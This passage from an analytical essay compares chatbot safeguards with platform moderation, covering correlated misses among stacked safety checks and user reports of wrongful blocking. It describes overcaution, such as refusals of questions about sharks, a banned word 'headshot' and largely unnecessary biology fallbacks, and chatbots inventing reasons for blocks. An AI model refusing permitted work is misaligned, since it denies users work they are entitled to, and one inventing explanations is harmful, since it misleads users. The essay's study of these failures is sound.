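Appel also suggests oversight boards. Meta's Oversight Board can decide whether to restore a particular post, but a ruling on one chatbot answer would settle very little because the model may word the next one differently. A board for chatbots would have to rule on the policy, or on how the model handles a whole set of test questions.

Carozza and Nossel want users to be able to object to an answer, get a reply and reach a person in cases of severe harm. This carries over well to bans because they last. It is less useful for a blocked answer, since a human reviewer's decision the next day may come too late to help. Objections would still be worth collecting because they would provide some of the evidence about false positives that platforms get from appeals.

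They also say that a chatbot must not regenerate content that the company has removed for good reason. This is much harder than matching copies of a removed image, as a platform can, because a chatbot can repeat a false accusation in new words each time. The company would have to recognise the claim itself. The same difficulty limits one of Vykhrest's examples, a database through which platforms share digital fingerprints of terrorist material.

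Carozza and Nossel call chatbots' content policies "paper-thin". Meta's policy for its chatbot is just over three pages long, against roughly 80 for its platforms, and OpenAI's guidelines are just over 1,000 words. Some of the difference is reasonable, because a chatbot company can write instructions into training that it doesn't publish as rules for users. But a user whose account is at risk needs to know what is forbidden. Carozza and Nossel belong to a body that interprets long written policies, so they may overrate such policies a little.

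The advice to think globally still applies to generative models despite all four differences. A classifier that handles Amharic badly will do so in a chat as well as on Facebook. Carozza and Nossel mention that OpenAI offers its products in more than 150 countries, but that all the members of its mental health council except one Briton live in North America.

### Willner's case against human moderators

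Dave Willner doubts that human moderation was ever good enough to copy. He was on Facebook's first team of moderators, helped write its early rules, and later ran trust and safety at OpenAI. In a talk reproduced by Iyer (2024) in *Transcript*, Willner divides moderation into choosing values and sorting posts according to them. He says that platforms mostly fail at the sorting, although the public argues about the values. Facebook struggled to get moderators to distinguish breastfeeding photographs consistently from other nudity, even though hardly anyone objected to the photographs in principle.

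According to Willner, people sort posts badly because they can use only about five or six pages of rules, get tired and bored, and work from a rough memory of the policy until doing so gets them into trouble. The next day they can't say why they made a particular decision. Older classifiers only reproduce these people's decisions, whereas a language model can read the policy again for every post. Within a week or two of getting access to GPT-4, Willner and a few engineers had it matching his decisions more than 90% of the time.

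He extends the argument to generative models because training a model to refuse also depends on people sorting examples into good and bad, so it can inherit the same mistakes. When ChatGPT launched, it wouldn't give facts about sharks because its training against violence also made it refuse questions about dangerous animals.

Willner's most striking evidence concerns twelve Facebook employees who had been reporting child abuse images for a year. When they separately sorted a set of images into those to report and those not to, they agreed only about 40% of the time. This probably means that all twelve agreed on 40% of the images, since 45% of pairs would have agreed even if the group had split six against six on every image. If each person judged 93% of the images correctly and erred independently, all twelve would agree on about 42%. The figure is therefore compatible with fairly good individual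 judgement, though a 7% error rate would still be worrying for material this serious.

Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* cites a 2023 OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 did about as well as people with light training, but worse than experienced, well-trained moderators. The article also mentions the labelling work in Kenya, and warns that models generate made-up facts and that governments could use cheap, accurate moderation to silence critics.

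The chart is out of date as a measure of what models can do. By Meta's figures, its 2026 systems make fewer mistakes on average than its reviewers. But the chart still supports the article's other conclusion, that moderators do better when a company trains them well and keeps them. Most of Willner's complaints about human moderators describe people who are tired, rushed and in a new job every nine months. Better conditions would answer part of his argument, although he compares improving them to designing a better radiation suit when a robot could do the work. He has a point about material that harms the people who view it.

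If Willner is right, the findings about quotas, fatigue and shortcuts don't carry over to the software layers of a chatbot's safeguards. The findings about vague rules and missing context still apply, because a model that doesn't receive the earlier messages lacks context, just as the Indian moderators did when they couldn't see the thread.

Willner also expects a model's biases to be easier to correct, because they stay the same long enough for engineers to study them. This stability is an advantage with a single check but can be a weakness with several, since checks that share a bias will miss the same things.

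### When two checks miss the same violation

Suppose that two checks examine every conversation and that either can block it. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of violations that they miss, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, with 0 meaning no correlation. The share that gets past both is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the probability that both checks miss if they are independent. The second is the covariance, which measures how much more often both miss than they would if they were independent. If each check misses 10%, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*.

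| Correlation between misses | Violations that both checks miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A small shared blind spot can produce a correlation of 0.5 between two checks' errors. If 100 of 1,900 violations are in a dialect missing from both checks' training data, and each check misses all 100 plus 5% of the other 1,800, then each misses 190, or 10%. If their errors on the other 1,800 are independent, both checks miss the same violation in only 4.5 of those cases on average. That makes 104.5 of the 1,900 violations that both miss, or 5.5%. Nearly all of these joint failures come from the dialect, and a third check trained on the same data would miss those 100 too.

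A shared policy has the same effect. If the written rules omit some kind of threat, two models that follow them perfectly will both let it through, and so will a human reviewer who follows them. Several classifiers can also pick up the same mistake from their labels, for example if the labellers in Nairobi all learned to treat an ambiguous story about rape in the same way.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a model and a judge from the same family can fail on the same input. It also warns that if the check on prompts can't process Telugu written in Latin letters, the check on answers probably can't either. A company that multiplied the two checks' miss rates measured in English would overestimate how well it protects users in India.

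Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks miss the same dangerous actions that AI agents might take on a computer, such as deleting a database. Two language models each missed about a tenth of the dangerous actions. Together they missed about a twentieth, roughly five times the share expected if their errors were independent, which implies a correlation of a little over 0.4. A language model paired with a set of fixed rules did about as well as expected for independent errors, even though the rules were less accurate than the model. Improving one check didn't necessarily improve the whole stack. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that the rest of the stack had missed.

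Nobody was trying to defeat the checks in Yang's test, so the results may overstate how well they would work against a determined attacker. Yang also couldn't determine how much of the correlation came from similar models and how much from cases that are difficult for any check. He counted cases that a check passed to a person as caught, which would have included the Tumbler Ridge account. Counting them as missed reversed five of his conclusions.

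Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The more accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies. This is only indirect evidence about safeguards, because a yes-or-no check has only one possible wrong answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), errors in forecasts by three companies' models had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

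Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that ten layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and once in ten if they were perfectly correlated. They conclude that a less reliable technique can deserve more research than a more reliable one if it fails in different circumstances. Human reviewers might be valuable for the same reason, even if models now make fewer mistakes.

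A reviewer who reads only flagged conversations can reduce false positives, as a platform's moderators do, but she can't catch anything the software missed. Adding automatic checks to a chatbot tends to increase false positives, because any of the checks can block a harmless request. If two checks each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, together they block about 2% if their errors are independent and about 1.5% if the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

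### What users say about wrongful blocking

In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied these safeguards from the user's side. They read the policies of 14 generative tools from US-based companies, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. They also searched Reddit for posts about moderation in creative tasks such as writing fiction or making pictures. They found 1,123 relevant posts about six of the tools and analysed a random sample of 130, along with 3,839 comments.

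The policies had prohibitions similar to those of platforms, but they offered users less. Only five of the 14 clearly described a way to appeal without taking legal action, and most of those appeals were about restricted accounts, not blocked prompts or answers. Only five explained how to report a bad answer for reasons other than copyright. Twelve made users responsible for the tool's output, which is hard to defend when users can't predict that output.

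On Reddit, users of all six tools gave examples of the safeguards stopping plainly malicious requests, and some welcomed this. But users of five tools described wrongful blocks. One asked for a portrait and found that the word "headshot" was banned, presumably because of its violent meaning. Another asked for pencil sketches of foxes, and the system withheld one of the four pictures. Users of all six tools complained that the safeguards ignored context, such as by treating a fight in a story as real violence. One person received so many warnings that he stopped trying new ideas and then stopped using the tool.

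Users complained about appeals for three of the tools. One user waited five months to get an account back. Others asked the chatbot why it had blocked them and got an invented reason. These cases may not contradict Willner's view that explanations are among language models' strengths, because in his arrangement the model that reads the policy also gives the reason. In a chat, a separate filter may have blocked the request, and the chatbot may have no more information about the block than the user does.

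The study can't show how often any of this happens. Gao and colleagues searched for words such as "censor" and "ban", which people use mostly when they are annoyed, and they counted a problem for a tool no matter how few users mentioned it. They found only seven relevant posts about Perplexity. Users may also misjudge their own requests, and they can't tell whether a filter or the model's training caused a refusal. The policies date from late 2024, and some have probably changed.

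Gao and colleagues recommend milder responses, such as a warning or a modified answer, when a false positive is likely. Anthropic's fallback is a response of this kind. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company as saying that more than 95% of early Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports fallbacks on roughly 8% of tasks in one outside test, mostly on science questions, and refusal rates of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions in another. These figures are compatible because most people seldom ask about biology or cybersecurity. An average across all users is therefore a poor guide to what a biologist experiences, just as Meta's averages are a poor guide to its moderation in Maltese.

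None of these is a false positive rate, since some fallbacks are justified. A later update gives a better idea of how many were not. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an August 2026 update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. If the new version still catches everything it should, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks was unnecessary, and the old version's precision was at most about 15%. Precision that low would be unsurprising for a rare violation. But the update may also have let some dangerous requests through, which the reduction alone can't rule out.

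Anthropic still deliberately accepts some wrongful blocking. For Fable 5.1, it chose a wider safety margin on cybersecurity because the model was more capable. It reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but said the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of its Opus 5 model. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests of any recent model. The trade-off is clearest in Sonnet 5, which refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's tests of its coding tool, but also refused more harmless ones.

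When a model refuses more harmful requests, its refusal rate on harmless ones should be reported too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of difficult cybersecurity tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Recall improved greatly, but a model that refused every question about cybersecurity would score 100% on the same tests.
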